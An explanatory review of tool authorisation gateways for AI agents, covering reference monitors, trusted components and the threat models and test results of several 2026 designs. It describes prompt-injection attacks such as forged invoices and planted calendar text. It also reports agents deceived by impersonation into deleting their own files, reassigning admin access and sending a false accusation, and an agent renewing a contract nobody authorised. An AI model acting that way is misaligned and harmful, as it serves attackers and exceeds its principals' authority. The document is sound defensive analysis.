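# What tool authorisation for AI agents must trust: identity, facts, policy, the gateway and human review

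## How a gateway decides, and what it means to trust a component

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on other computer systems as well as producing text. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a named operation with given arguments, such as paying a certain sum into a certain bank account. A call's effect is the change it causes, such as money moved or a file deleted. Many agents can act only through a gateway, a component that receives each tool call and allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for approval. Papers also call the gateway a proxy, monitor, broker or mediator.

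The range of operations open to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share of tools that take actions. A password or key may admit an agent to a payment system, but the gateway still has to decide, for each call, which payments the agent may make and for whom.

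### One payment, step by step

Suppose Dana, who works in a company's finance office, asks an accounts agent to pay invoice 4417, a supplier's bill for 1,800 euros. The company has written a policy, which is the set of rules that the gateway applies. The first rule is that the agent may pay only into verified accounts, whose ownership the company has confirmed. The second is that any payment above 2,000 euros also needs approval from a reviewer, who may be a person or a model acting in a person's place. The reviewer decides the tool calls that the policy will not settle alone.

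The agent reads the amount and account number from the invoice and proposes a call to the payment tool. The gateway first identifies the two principals, the accounts agent and Dana (a principal is a person, agent or service in whose name a request is made). It then looks up the facts, meaning the information the policy needs, which are Dana's role, the status of the supplier's account, and whether she holds a grant, a recorded permission to have supplier invoices paid. Then it applies the rules. The account is verified and 1,800 euros is below the 2,000-euro limit, so the gateway allows the call, the payment tool runs and a record goes into the log. If the account had been unverified, the gateway would have denied the call. If the invoice had been for 2,400 euros, the gateway would have sent it to a reviewer and held the payment until the reviewer answered.

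Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a working product of this kind with a somewhat longer path. For each request, its decision service reads counters of the agent's recent calls, works out which registered tool the call is aimed at, and evaluates the policy in two separate engines, which must agree. It then checks grants, earlier approvals and "kill switches", which are flags that let an operator stop an agent or a tool at once. It logs the decision and only then returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL. Separate software wrapped around the tool acts on the answer. Many designs split deciding from enforcing in this way, and "gateway" covers both.

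A gateway also needs a rule for when it cannot complete a check, for example because a database is down. It can fail closed (refuse the call) or fail open (let the call through). Oathpost supports both and fails open by default. If a company never changed this setting, its agent's payments would go through unchecked during such an outage.

Readers can easily infer too much from the record. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault into the system over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and found no case in which the service returned a decision without logging it. But 287 requests left a log entry although the client never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An entry allowing 1,800 euros for invoice 4417 is evidence that the gateway permitted the payment, but showing that the money left the bank requires separate evidence.

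### Why the check sits outside the model

Writing the two rules into the agent's instructions would be simpler than using a gateway, but less reliable, because the company's rules, Dana's request and the text of the invoice all reach the model as one body of text. Surapani and colleagues describe the model as treating all of it as equally authoritative, which is a little too strong. Developers train models to rank the company's instructions above text found in a document, and the same review credits this training with lowering the rate of bad proposals. But the training only makes models tend to follow that ranking, so an attacker may still get a model to break it.

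The usual attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent act for them. A forged invoice might include new bank details. If the model accepts them, it proposes a payment to the attacker's account on Dana's authority. Security engineers call a program whose authority an attacker uses in this way a confused deputy. According to OpenAI's guide for security teams, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), retrieved documents can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions can, and instructions alone are a weak defence. The guide puts payment thresholds in enforced policy instead.

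Surapani and colleagues trace a worked example from start to finish. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to go to an outside address. The model proposes two calls, one to look up the salary and one to send an email. The check denies both, because the user's task covered reading the calendar and nothing more, and because the request came from untrusted text. Neither denial depends on anyone recognising the sentence as an attack. In Dana's case, likewise, the gateway need not notice the forged line. It looks up the new account, finds no verification and refuses. (It would let through an injected payment of 1,800 euros to some other verified account, so the protection extends exactly as far as the rules do.)

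Filters and training, by contrast, have to work against every phrasing an attacker can think of, and the attacker can keep trying. If an injection works on 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A 2% failure rate might be tolerable in a writing assistant, but it is too high for protecting irreversible payments.

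Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) argue in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that telling a model to follow a policy cannot prevent it from bypassing the policy if the same model, or the software that runs it, controls the path to execution. They compared three arrangements on 36 simulated attacks, including substituted recipients, expired mandates, replayed authorisations and injected text. All 36 attacks succeeded when the agent could reach the payment step directly, and 20 succeeded when the software running the agent did the checking. A separate control component, which issued a single-use authorisation tied to the exact payment, stopped all 36 attacks and allowed all eight legitimate requests.

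These figures come from scripted cases, with no language model involved. Gong and colleagues point out that we should expect perfect scores when a mechanism is either mandatory or missing. The experiment confirms that a separate check blocks what its builders designed it to block, but it does not measure how often real attacks would get past a real company's agent.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a small, independent check is much older than language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to work out how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James Anderson, 1972), starts the design of a secure system by defining the threats it must resist. Engineers now call such a definition a threat model, which covers who might attack, what they control and which attacks the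 design does not try to stop.

The attacker who worried the panel was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs and run them. Guards and locked doors are no help against someone already inside. The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind it may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

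1. Every access must go through it. If the designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and must meet the same standards. Security engineers call this property complete mediation.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the check can choose its result.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

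Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while it was doing work on a user's behalf. So some accesses escaped the check. One could reply that the operating system was itself the check, but it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testing by attack could not fill the gap either. Anderson observed that when a team of friendly attackers fails to break in, the security of the system is simply unknown. (None of the teams he knew of had failed.)

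An AI agent is much like the 1972 attacker. It has legitimate access, it can combine operations in ways nobody planned, and a prompt injection may make it follow someone else's instructions. The three requirements therefore apply with little change. The agent must have no way to pay except through the gateway. The gateway must be protected from changes by the agent or anyone who can influence it. It must also be simple enough to verify, and every database and service it consults makes verification harder.

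The threat model needs more detail than it did in 1972. According to OpenAI's guide, it should connect the authorised task, the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority the agent can exercise. For Dana's agent, the task is one invoice, and the inputs include anything a supplier can send. The authority is much wider than the task, because the agent can pay any verified account up to 2,000 euros at a time without human review. Surapani and colleagues list the possible attackers as a careless or malicious user, an outsider who controls text that a tool returns, a compromised helper agent, a dishonest tool provider, someone on the network, and an insider who hands out overly broad credentials. They mostly leave out tampering with the model's training or with the hardware, and they assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious. This last assumption hardly matters for the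 decision on a single call, because the gateway makes the same decision whether the model was mistaken, deceived or hostile. It matters more for complete mediation, since a hostile model might look for a way around the gateway.

### Trusted, and trustworthy

Anderson's report also listed the assumptions behind the reference monitor: correct identification of every user, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. A check can meet all three requirements and still give the wrong answer if something it depends on fails.

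The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, defines the trusted computing base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", covering the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. Under this definition, correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. Writers on agents tend to include such inputs in the trusted computing base, using the term for all the components whose failure can break the security guarantee.

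A component belongs to the trusted computing base if an unauthorised payment could go through when that component is wrong or in an attacker's hands. This includes the gateway software, the service that logs Dana in, the database of verified accounts, the policy file and everyone who can edit it, and the store of payment credentials. For payments above 2,000 euros, it also includes the human reviewer. It doesn't include the language model, as long as the other components work correctly, and removing the model from the trusted computing base is the main thing a gateway achieves.

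Ross Anderson's standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In his example, an intelligence employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this distinction through the field's history. In the 1980s, engineers called a component trustworthy if it came with evidence that it would not fail, whereas trusted components were "those that can hurt you". Gollmann wrote that a trusted computing base requires trust but does not guarantee it.

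Moving the account check from the model to a database means the company must trust the database for that check instead. Any supplier can send text to the model in an invoice, but the company hopes that no supplier can reach the database.

### What the gateway guarantees

The gateway's guarantee is a conditional. No unauthorised payment takes place if all of the following hold:

1. Identity: the gateway knows which person and which agent are behind the request.
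2. Facts: the information the policy uses is true, and still true when the payment runs.
3. Policy: the rules permit only what the company means to permit.
4. Mediation: every payment passes through the gateway.
5. Gateway: its software works as designed, and no attacker controls it or holds its credentials.
6. Review: the reviewer sees the payment that will actually run, judges it soundly, and approves that payment only.

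The Orange Book also lists six requirements: an explicit policy, labels on data, identification of users, an audit trail, independent evaluation, and continuous protection against tampering. It does not list human approval of individual actions.

"Unauthorised" has to mean that the company never gave permission for the payment. If it meant only that a rule forbids the payment, the third condition would be true by definition. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing subscription to document-signing software and tries to renew it so the agent can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, yet nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Gong and colleagues describe a similar limit of payment ledgers, which can enforce the authority someone has granted but cannot make it legitimate.

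When a condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but a bad payment doesn't necessarily follow. An impostor who passes as Dana still cannot pay an unverified account. How much one condition can make up for another depends on the call. Invoice 4417 is under the threshold, so no reviewer will see it, and the guarantee depends entirely on the first five conditions. If the invoice were for 2,400 euros, a reviewer might catch a falsely verified account, but only by checking a source other than the incorrect database.

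Residual risk is the harm that remains possible when a control works as designed, or when one of its stated assumptions fails. OpenAI's guide uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm still possible once controls are in force. Some risk remains even if all six conditions hold, because the guarantee covers only payments. An agent that may read every invoice can still disclose their contents through another tool. The rest of the risk depends on which condition has failed. If an attacker gets an account marked as verified, the agent can send it payments of up to 2,000 euros each without any person seeing them, and neither of the company's two rules limits the number of payments.

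## What published designs ask their users to trust

Gateway designers publish their own versions of these six conditions, usually as a threat model. Six designs from 2026 cover much of the range, and all treat the language model as untrusted.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway that gives each approved call a short-lived signed token, valid for only one agent, action, resource and session. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE), which sits between an agent and a data source. It can narrow a query before it reaches the source and remove records or fields from the answer. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes HCP, a single program that holds the grants, the data and the log. With HCP, an agent can work with references to data, called handles,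 without seeing the data itself.

The other three designs rely more on proof, the user's request and observation, respectively. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) combines a policy language with a decision program and gives computer proofs of theorems about that program. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) turns each user request into a certificate that narrows the agent's standing permissions to what the request needs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), designed for agents that type shell commands, runs each command first in a disposable layer over the file system, observes what it does, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them.

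Several of these designs rely on adapters (OBPE calls them connectors). An adapter is the code that links the gateway to a particular tool and declares what each of the tool's operations does.

| Design | Trusted | Untrusted | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, Suresh and Gao | Policy engine, tool wrapper, gateway, signing keys, network transport; the policy and its labels | Model, retrieved content, tool outputs, messages between agents | Forged signatures; calls that bypass the wrapper; harmful text replies |
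| Agenra, Shivakumar and colleagues | Python code around the core; Lean compiler and runtime; tool declarations, source labels, scanners, reviewers | The agent's choice of calls, arguments and order; text in documents and tool results | Working out what the user intended; labelling arbitrary content; timing leaks and hidden reads |
| OBPE, Millstone and colleagues | Platform that identifies the agent, proxy, connector, data owner who writes the policy, data source | Model, prompt, returned text, arguments the agent writes | Compromised platform or proxy; malicious policy authors; supply-chain attacks; paths around the proxy; timing leaks |
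| HCP, Liu | Host program, identity settings, approval channel, the runtime and its stores, adapters | Tool descriptions and outputs, the agent's requests, copied or replayed handles and approvals | Forged identities; hostile adapters; false permission declarations; routes outside the runtime |
| Intent layer, Zhu and Wang | Gateway, standing policy, separation of the user's message from other text, adapters' declarations | Model, planner, the classifier that reads the request, outside content | Malicious operators; dishonest adapters; direct database compromise; stolen gateway keys |
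| Tether, Sistla and colleagues | Operating-system kernel, system-call tracer, file-system layer, network proxy, translation of observed actions into policy terms, Lean | Model and every command it issues, even when the attacker knows the policy | Kernel exploits; sandbox escapes; changes to the monitor or its rules |

### Recurring exclusions

No design in the table protects against an attacker who controls the gateway, and the gateway can include more code than it appears to. HCP's adapters run in the same process as the runtime, so a malicious adapter could call internal functions or change stored records. Liu rejects calling such adapters "partially trusted" because the phrase would hide how much depends on them. Agenra keeps the agent away from the monitor's controls within one Python process, but hostile Python code could get past that separation. A company that installs someone else's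 adapter in either system must therefore trust whoever wrote it.

Designs also commonly assume that data is labelled correctly. Sistla and colleagues do not list labels among Tether's trusted components, although the user supplies the starting labels and the policy depends on them. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory into the same file, and tries to upload it again with an identical command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory gave the file its "sensitive" label. If the user had left the inventory labelled public, Tether would have allowed both uploads.

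Liu measured this dependence with real tool servers. Every configuration, including a separate system called ChainCaps, released a secret whose label was missing or wrong. *APPA* (2026) marks unlabelled tool results as unknown instead of assuming a default, which helps with missing labels but not false ones.

OBPE's threat model excludes malicious policy authors, and Millstone and colleagues add that the system cannot correct an honest policy author's mistakes either. Zhu and Wang's threat model is less clear. It lists operators who grant too much and tools whose real effects differ from the declared ones as adversaries, but it also assumes that the standing policy is correct and the declarations are accurate. The design therefore gives less protection than the list of adversaries suggests.

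Two designs also rely on trusted sources for the facts behind a policy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, but excludes the case in which someone corrupts the list of verified accounts at its source. At Dana's company, that exclusion would cover an attacker who gets an account marked as verified. CommitGate, the check in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), relies on the issuers of its facts to sign honestly.

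Claims of complete mediation usually depend on how the system is installed. *Causality Laundering* (2026) makes the claim for its proxy, ARM, because the deployment it describes has no other route to the tools. Whoever installs the proxy has to ensure that this is true. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors in this position see only the actions an agent declares, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that a compromised agent with built-in tools can act without consulting the gateway.

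Designers also take approvals largely on trust. HCP checks that nobody has altered or reused an approval, but Liu notes that an intact approval is not evidence that a person reviewed anything. Agenra's monitor checks that an approval exists and then uses it up, but does not check whether the reviewer was right.

A designer can remove some of these assumptions, but usually has to make others instead. HCP and Agenra trust tools to behave as declared, whereas *ACLE-MCP* (2026) accounts for the possibility that the program behind a remote tool is outdated, swapped or compromised, but leaves prompt injection out of scope. Tether observes what a command does, so it doesn't need the command's effects to be declared, but it has to trust the kernel and the tracer to observe correctly.

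### What holds when the assumptions hold

Liu's benchmark is useful because it supplies correct identities, grants and labels and then tests the checks themselves. It covers eight invariants, which are properties that should hold for every call:

1. A tool's description cannot give anyone permission to use it.
2. An approval counts only alongside a matching grant.
3. The system works out for itself which resource a call will touch, whatever the caller says.
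4. Permission belongs to a particular caller, who may be someone acting under a valid delegation.
5. A grant covers only the stated operation and resource, and ends when it expires or someone revokes it.
6. When data moves through an explicit transfer, the system checks its owner and label against what the destination accepts.
7. Each refused attempt leaves its own record.
8. A call must carry the right protocol context, and an approval works once, for the original request.

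A script ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows against five configurations. The fifth was a gateway that Liu wrote separately from HCP, with no shared code. It enforces the same eight invariants as HCP and splits the work with the service behind it.

| Configuration | Attacks stopped | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No authorisation checks | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Basic connection checks, with every prompt approved | 7 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
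| The same checks, with every high-risk prompt refused | 14 of 18 (1 inconclusive) | 14 of 25 |
| HCP | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Independent gateway | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

Refusing every high-risk prompt lost ten more legitimate workflows than approving every prompt, and three attacks still succeeded. The last two rows suggest that the checks matter more than whether one program performs them all. They cannot show that the eight invariants are sufficient, because both systems received the same facts and would make the same mistake if a fact were wrong.

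Liu then tested 16 copies of HCP, each with one check removed. Nine of the removals let at least one attack through, and removing grant matching let six through. The other seven let none through, but separate, targeted tests exposed the effect of six of them. One of these six was the check that works out which resource a call will touch. A system without it would still have scored 18 of 18 and 25 of 25, but a targeted test produced an unauthorised read. The seventh removal was logging, which blocks nothing. A perfect score on these attacks is therefore weak evidence that every check works.

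The sixth invariant also has a limit, because an agent that has read a secret can pass the text as an ordinary argument to any destination it may write to. Both HCP and the independent gateway allowed this. A stricter rule that stopped the agent from sending anything outside after it had read a secret prevented the leak, but it also blocked unrelated, harmless notes. Keeping the secret behind a handle that the agent could not open did not block those notes, and it prevented the leak unless the agent already knew the secret from somewhere else.

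Liu's script always attempts the attack, so the results cannot show how often a model would do so. The tests also do not cover forged identities or an approval channel that fails to convey the configured decision. Liu built the attacks around known properties, so the score does not estimate performance against new kinds of attack.

### Live models and replayed calls

Liu addressed the first of these gaps by running live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging. Each task's grants allowed the model to read everything and to make the changes in the benchmark's reference solution. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol encountered the planted text in 141 of 144 sessions but never attempted the attacker's goal, so its runs don't show whether the gateways would block an attack. The other model, deepseek-v4-pro, achieved four attacker goals without a gateway,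 including a money transfer and a phishing message. When it ran with a gateway, the gateways blocked all ten calls it made toward such goals, seven under the independent gateway and three under HCP.

The difference in attack success was not statistically significant, because the outcome changed on only three tasks, though the ten blocked calls are encouraging. In a follow-up, three more models faced an attacker who could revise the planted text after a failure. None attempted the attacker's goal in 209 completed tests, even without a gateway. On tasks with no attack, the gateways lowered the models' success rate, from 68 of 69 sessions without a gateway to 60 of 68 with the independent one and 59 of 67 with HCP.

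Liu replayed 3,299 recorded calls, including 241 refused writes, to check whether the gateways had refused calls over trivial differences. Of the refused writes, 219 differed in substance from the reference solution, 15 used a tool that the reference did not, six were unclear and one was equivalent. More lenient matching of dates, city names and letter case would have admitted none of them.

Some of the refusals may still have been wrong, because a reference solution is only one acceptable way to do a task and the user might have been happy with another. But approving everything would have been worse. When Liu reversed the first refusal in each affected run, attackers achieved four of their goals across 110 runs.

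### What Agenra's proofs cover

Agenra provides stronger evidence about a smaller part of the system. Its decision program, the core, is written in Lean, a programming language with a small, trusted checker that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The theorems about the core therefore apply to functions that run in the deployed system.

Shivakumar and colleagues use the example of an agent that must send Alice one email containing the public part of a private report. The agent reads the report, runs an operation called Sanitize to select the public fields, looks up Alice in a designated directory and proposes the email. The core checks that the body came from Sanitize and is labelled "Public", that the recipient matches the directory's address, and that the agent has a send left. The core deducts the send before Python code contacts the mail server, so a failed attempt still counts.

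A label records a value's sensitivity *s*, a set of categories *C* (such as credentials), and whether its origin is trusted, *t*. When an operation uses two values, the core combines their labels:

(*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

When two values are combined, the result has the higher of their sensitivities, the categories of both, and a trusted origin only if both had one. Adding public text to a private report therefore leaves the report private.

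The proofs show that any argument required to come from a particular operation did come from it, and that the core uses up an approval before the call goes out. For a restricted class of operations, they also show that confidential data can leave only through an approved release step such as Sanitize. This last result assumes accurate labels and a complete record of which values each operation used.

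The main theorem concerns changes to a policy. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the core counts each deletion against the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission, the one for B, to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up that permission, and a later deletion of B fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which nobody intended. Agenra can certify that a change preserves every sequence of calls that used to work. In a test on 51 changes, it certified all 21 that did so and none of the 30 that did not. The certificate does not prove that a change is safe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email.

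Much of the system lies outside the proofs. Python code translates the policy for the core and must then run exactly the call that the core approved. If a surrounding framework logs a refusal but runs the tool anyway, the email is sent even though the theorems still hold. The company also has to trust the label on each source, the content scanners and the reviewer's judgement, and to trust that Sanitize removes every secret.

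Shivakumar and colleagues found two gaps in their own example policy. The first version did not require the email's body to come from Sanitize. When they replayed calls captured in agent trials, that version allowed five that a hand-written guard refused. A new rule fixed this, but the agent could still run Sanitize on an attacker's text instead of the report and send Alice the result. A second rule prevented that. The core could not have detected either omission, because it only enforces the rules it has.

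Tether also uses Lean, to prove facts about how policy rules combine, such as that their order makes no difference. Its least certain step is inferring what a command did from the system calls it made. Sistla and colleagues tested this step by running large numbers of generated cases. On two benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack in scope, but it also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and activity that Tether cannot trace in detail, such as database queries.

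### Deterministic checks and their guarantees

Suresh and Gao call AgentCap's guarantee deterministic, provided its assumptions hold. A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same inputs, which here are the proposed call, the facts and labels, and the policy. Persuasive text in an invoice cannot change how the check works. But an error in the facts, labels or policy can make the answer wrong every time, and an attacker who finds the error can rely on it.

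The AgentCap experiments contain errors of this kind. With GPT-4o as the agent, the gateway cut the rate of successful attacks from 45.63% to 5.09% on AgentDojo and from 23.24% to 8.63% on InjecAgent, another collection of injection attacks. Suresh and Gao trace the remaining successes to three causes. Some attacks needed only a text reply to succeed, which no gateway for tool calls would stop. Some changed an argument that the policy did not mark for checking, and others arrived through a field that the policy left unlabelled. Suresh and Gao classify the last two as policy gaps rather than enforcement failures. This distinction helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it does not change the company's loss from a misdirected payment.

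With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either benchmark. Suresh and Gao had finalised the policies before the runs, so the gaps were presumably still there, and GPT-5.4 made no calls that exploited them. The result therefore depends partly on the model, even though the gateway was supposed to remove the need to trust the model.

A correct decision can also have the wrong effect. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under five conditions, an agent's own policy cannot widen the data owner's limits. One is that a query keeps both the agent's filters and the restrictions OBPE adds. A fault in the simulated data source broke this condition in 116 trials and made a filter too broad in 65 of them. OBPE's later filtering still kept protected data out of the agent's context, and excluding these trials hardly changed the results.

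Millstone and colleagues counted a trial as a failure when protected data reached the agent, the agent's answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change went through. Across four models that already had written data-handling rules, OBPE reduced failures from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because the test set included many requests that the policy was meant to stop.

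Some information leaked even though OBPE worked correctly. In four of 1,065 trials, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, it searched on a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matching rows. The policy permitted each step, and the proofs do not cover what an agent can infer from permitted answers.

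Zhu and Wang separate two guarantees. The first is that a model that misreads a request cannot give the agent more authority than the company already allows, because the certificate can only narrow the standing policy. The second, that the agent stays within what the user asked for, depends on an accurate certificate. In trials with live models, the layer accepted authority beyond the request at rates of 9% to 27%, though only for drafts that never ran. The first guarantee also requires every call to pass through an uncompromised gateway, although Zhu and Wang call it unconditional.

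## Who is asking: tying a request to a person, an agent and a session

Before the gateway can apply any rule to a request to pay invoice 4417, it must separately identify the user behind the request, the agent making it, the session or task it belongs to, and whose authority the agent is acting on. In the simplest case, these are Dana, the accounts agent, the task of paying that invoice, and Dana again. But one agent may serve a dozen people, Dana may have several agents running, and a session she opened to pay one invoice may still be open that afternoon.

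Many companies rely on a single credential that doesn't fully identify the person, agent and session behind a request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (secret strings that programs present instead of passwords) and that only 21.9% treat an agent as a principal in its own right. A shared key identifies the caller as some piece of finance software, but not the person it is working for. If the agent uses Dana's own login instead, the gateway attributes the request to Dana whether she or the agent made it.

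Otsuka and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "which agent": the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, and the copy running on a particular machine. Existing systems can check a running copy's properties and then issue it a short-lived certificate. The certificate proves that a trusted program is connected, but not what the program will do next. For example, an agent that reads a forged invoice may behave differently while its certificate remains valid.

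### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, where it recorded usage. One user named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

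The operating system identified the compiler correctly, and nobody impersonated anyone. UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler had two sources of authority. The user let it write in the user's directory, and the administrator let it write to the billing file. It used the administrator's authority on a file the user had chosen. The incident convinced Hardy that systems needed capabilities, which are references that name an object and carry the permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user would have had one for the billing file.

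The same thing can happen with invoices. Suppose the accounts agent holds one credential for the whole finance office, and anyone in the company can message it. Tom, who works in the warehouse and isn't authorised to have invoices paid, asks it to pay a supplier 1,800 euros. The gateway accepts the finance credential, checks that the account is verified, and allows the payment. Nothing checked whether Tom was entitled to use the finance office's authority. A better rule about amounts or accounts wouldn't fix this, because Dana may legitimately ask for the same payment. As long as the gateway can identify only the shared credential, it must either allow the payment for everyone who can reach the agent or block it for all of them.

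### When the model decides who is speaking

Some systems leave it to the model to work out who is giving it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents file access and accounts for email and the chat service Discord, then had twenty researchers try to break the agents over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who was supposed to have the final say.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" to match the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files containing its memory, tool settings and conversation records, and reassigned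 administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash email a made-up accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list.

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this route, so a run of failed attempts is poor evidence that an agent can recognise its owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without a stable ID.

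In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate and messaged Andy's Discord account, asking him to confirm his identity. The reply was "I am still me, your creator", and both agents treated the matter as settled. The email was false, but a thief in control of the account could have sent the same reply. Each agent also took the other's agreement as reassurance, although both relied on the same account. They rejected the other kinds of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who had lost the account would have had no way to regain control.

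These individual cases show that a model can judge identity sensibly in one conversation and no longer have the basis for that judgement in the next. They don't show how often such attacks succeed.

### Binding each message to a person

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* takes this judgement away from the model. With Dana as the user, it works as follows:

1. Dana receives a secret key when she enrols. The gateway keeps its copy on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for that machine.
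2. When Dana sends a message, her software uses the key to compute a message authentication code, a tag that nobody can produce without the key. The tag covers her user ID, the session ID, a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the message, the time, and a nonce, which is a random value for one-time use.
3. The gateway rejects the message if the tag is wrong, if the time is outside a 300-second window, or if it has seen the nonce before.
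4. The first valid message ties the session to Dana, and the gateway then rejects messages from anyone else in that session.
5. Each valid message becomes the session's "active message" for a limited time. The agent must quote its identifier with every tool call, and the gateway applies Dana's permissions to the call.

In symbols, the tag is

*tag* = HMAC(*key*, *user*, *session*, hash(*message*), *nonce*, *time*)

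where HMAC is a standard way of computing such codes. The agent's software also has a token of its own, which identifies the software and never stands for a user. Keeping Dana's key off the agent's machine matters because a compromised agent that had the key could write its own instructions and sign them as Dana. Changing a display name to "Chris" would achieve nothing here, because a name does not produce a valid tag.

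The developer tested 15 models on eight attacks based on the cases from Shapira and colleagues. Among models that faced all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway, none of the dangerous calls reached a tool, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. This shows that the policy's rule reserving dangerous tools for owners worked, but it is little evidence about the identity check, because the test setup gave the gateway the information that the caller was not the owner in advance.

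In a more informative comparison on nine of the cases, the full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked each call's arguments but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needed, such as a command line, so the version without identity had the same options as the gateway with the shared finance credential. A version with only delegation tokens blocked none. The developer wrote both reduced versions, and the nine cases come from the collection that motivated the design, so the scores don't predict performance elsewhere.

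Identity made no difference on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, because the attacker's text arrived in the user's own session and the user's permissions applied to it. The gateway used a list of known payees to block seven calls that served the attacker, but the list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Identity would not help with Dana's forged invoice either. The gateway would confirm that Dana had recently sent a message, but that would not help it spot the attacker's payment.

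The tag proves what Dana wrote, but the gateway does not compare her message with the call that follows. If she asks for one invoice to be paid and the agent pays another, the call carries the same valid identifier as the correct one would. *aiAuthZ* also notes two limits of the cryptography. If a company runs several copies of the gateway, they must share a record of used nonces, or one copy may accept a message that another has already processed. And because the gateway holds the same key as Dana, it could produce her tags itself. The company can therefore rely on the log to show that Dana sent a message, but an outsider who distrusts the company cannot. Public-key signatures would remove this last problem, but checks would be slower and managing keys would take more work.

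### Delegation that can only narrow

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, and each handover raises the question of authority again. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that permissions should only ever shrink along the way. A scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may see (*D*), and the combinations of actions it must not perform (*X*). When one principal delegates to another, software outside the model combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

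(*R*₁, *A*₁, *D*₁, *X*₁) ⊓ (*R*₂, *A*₂, *D*₂, *X*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

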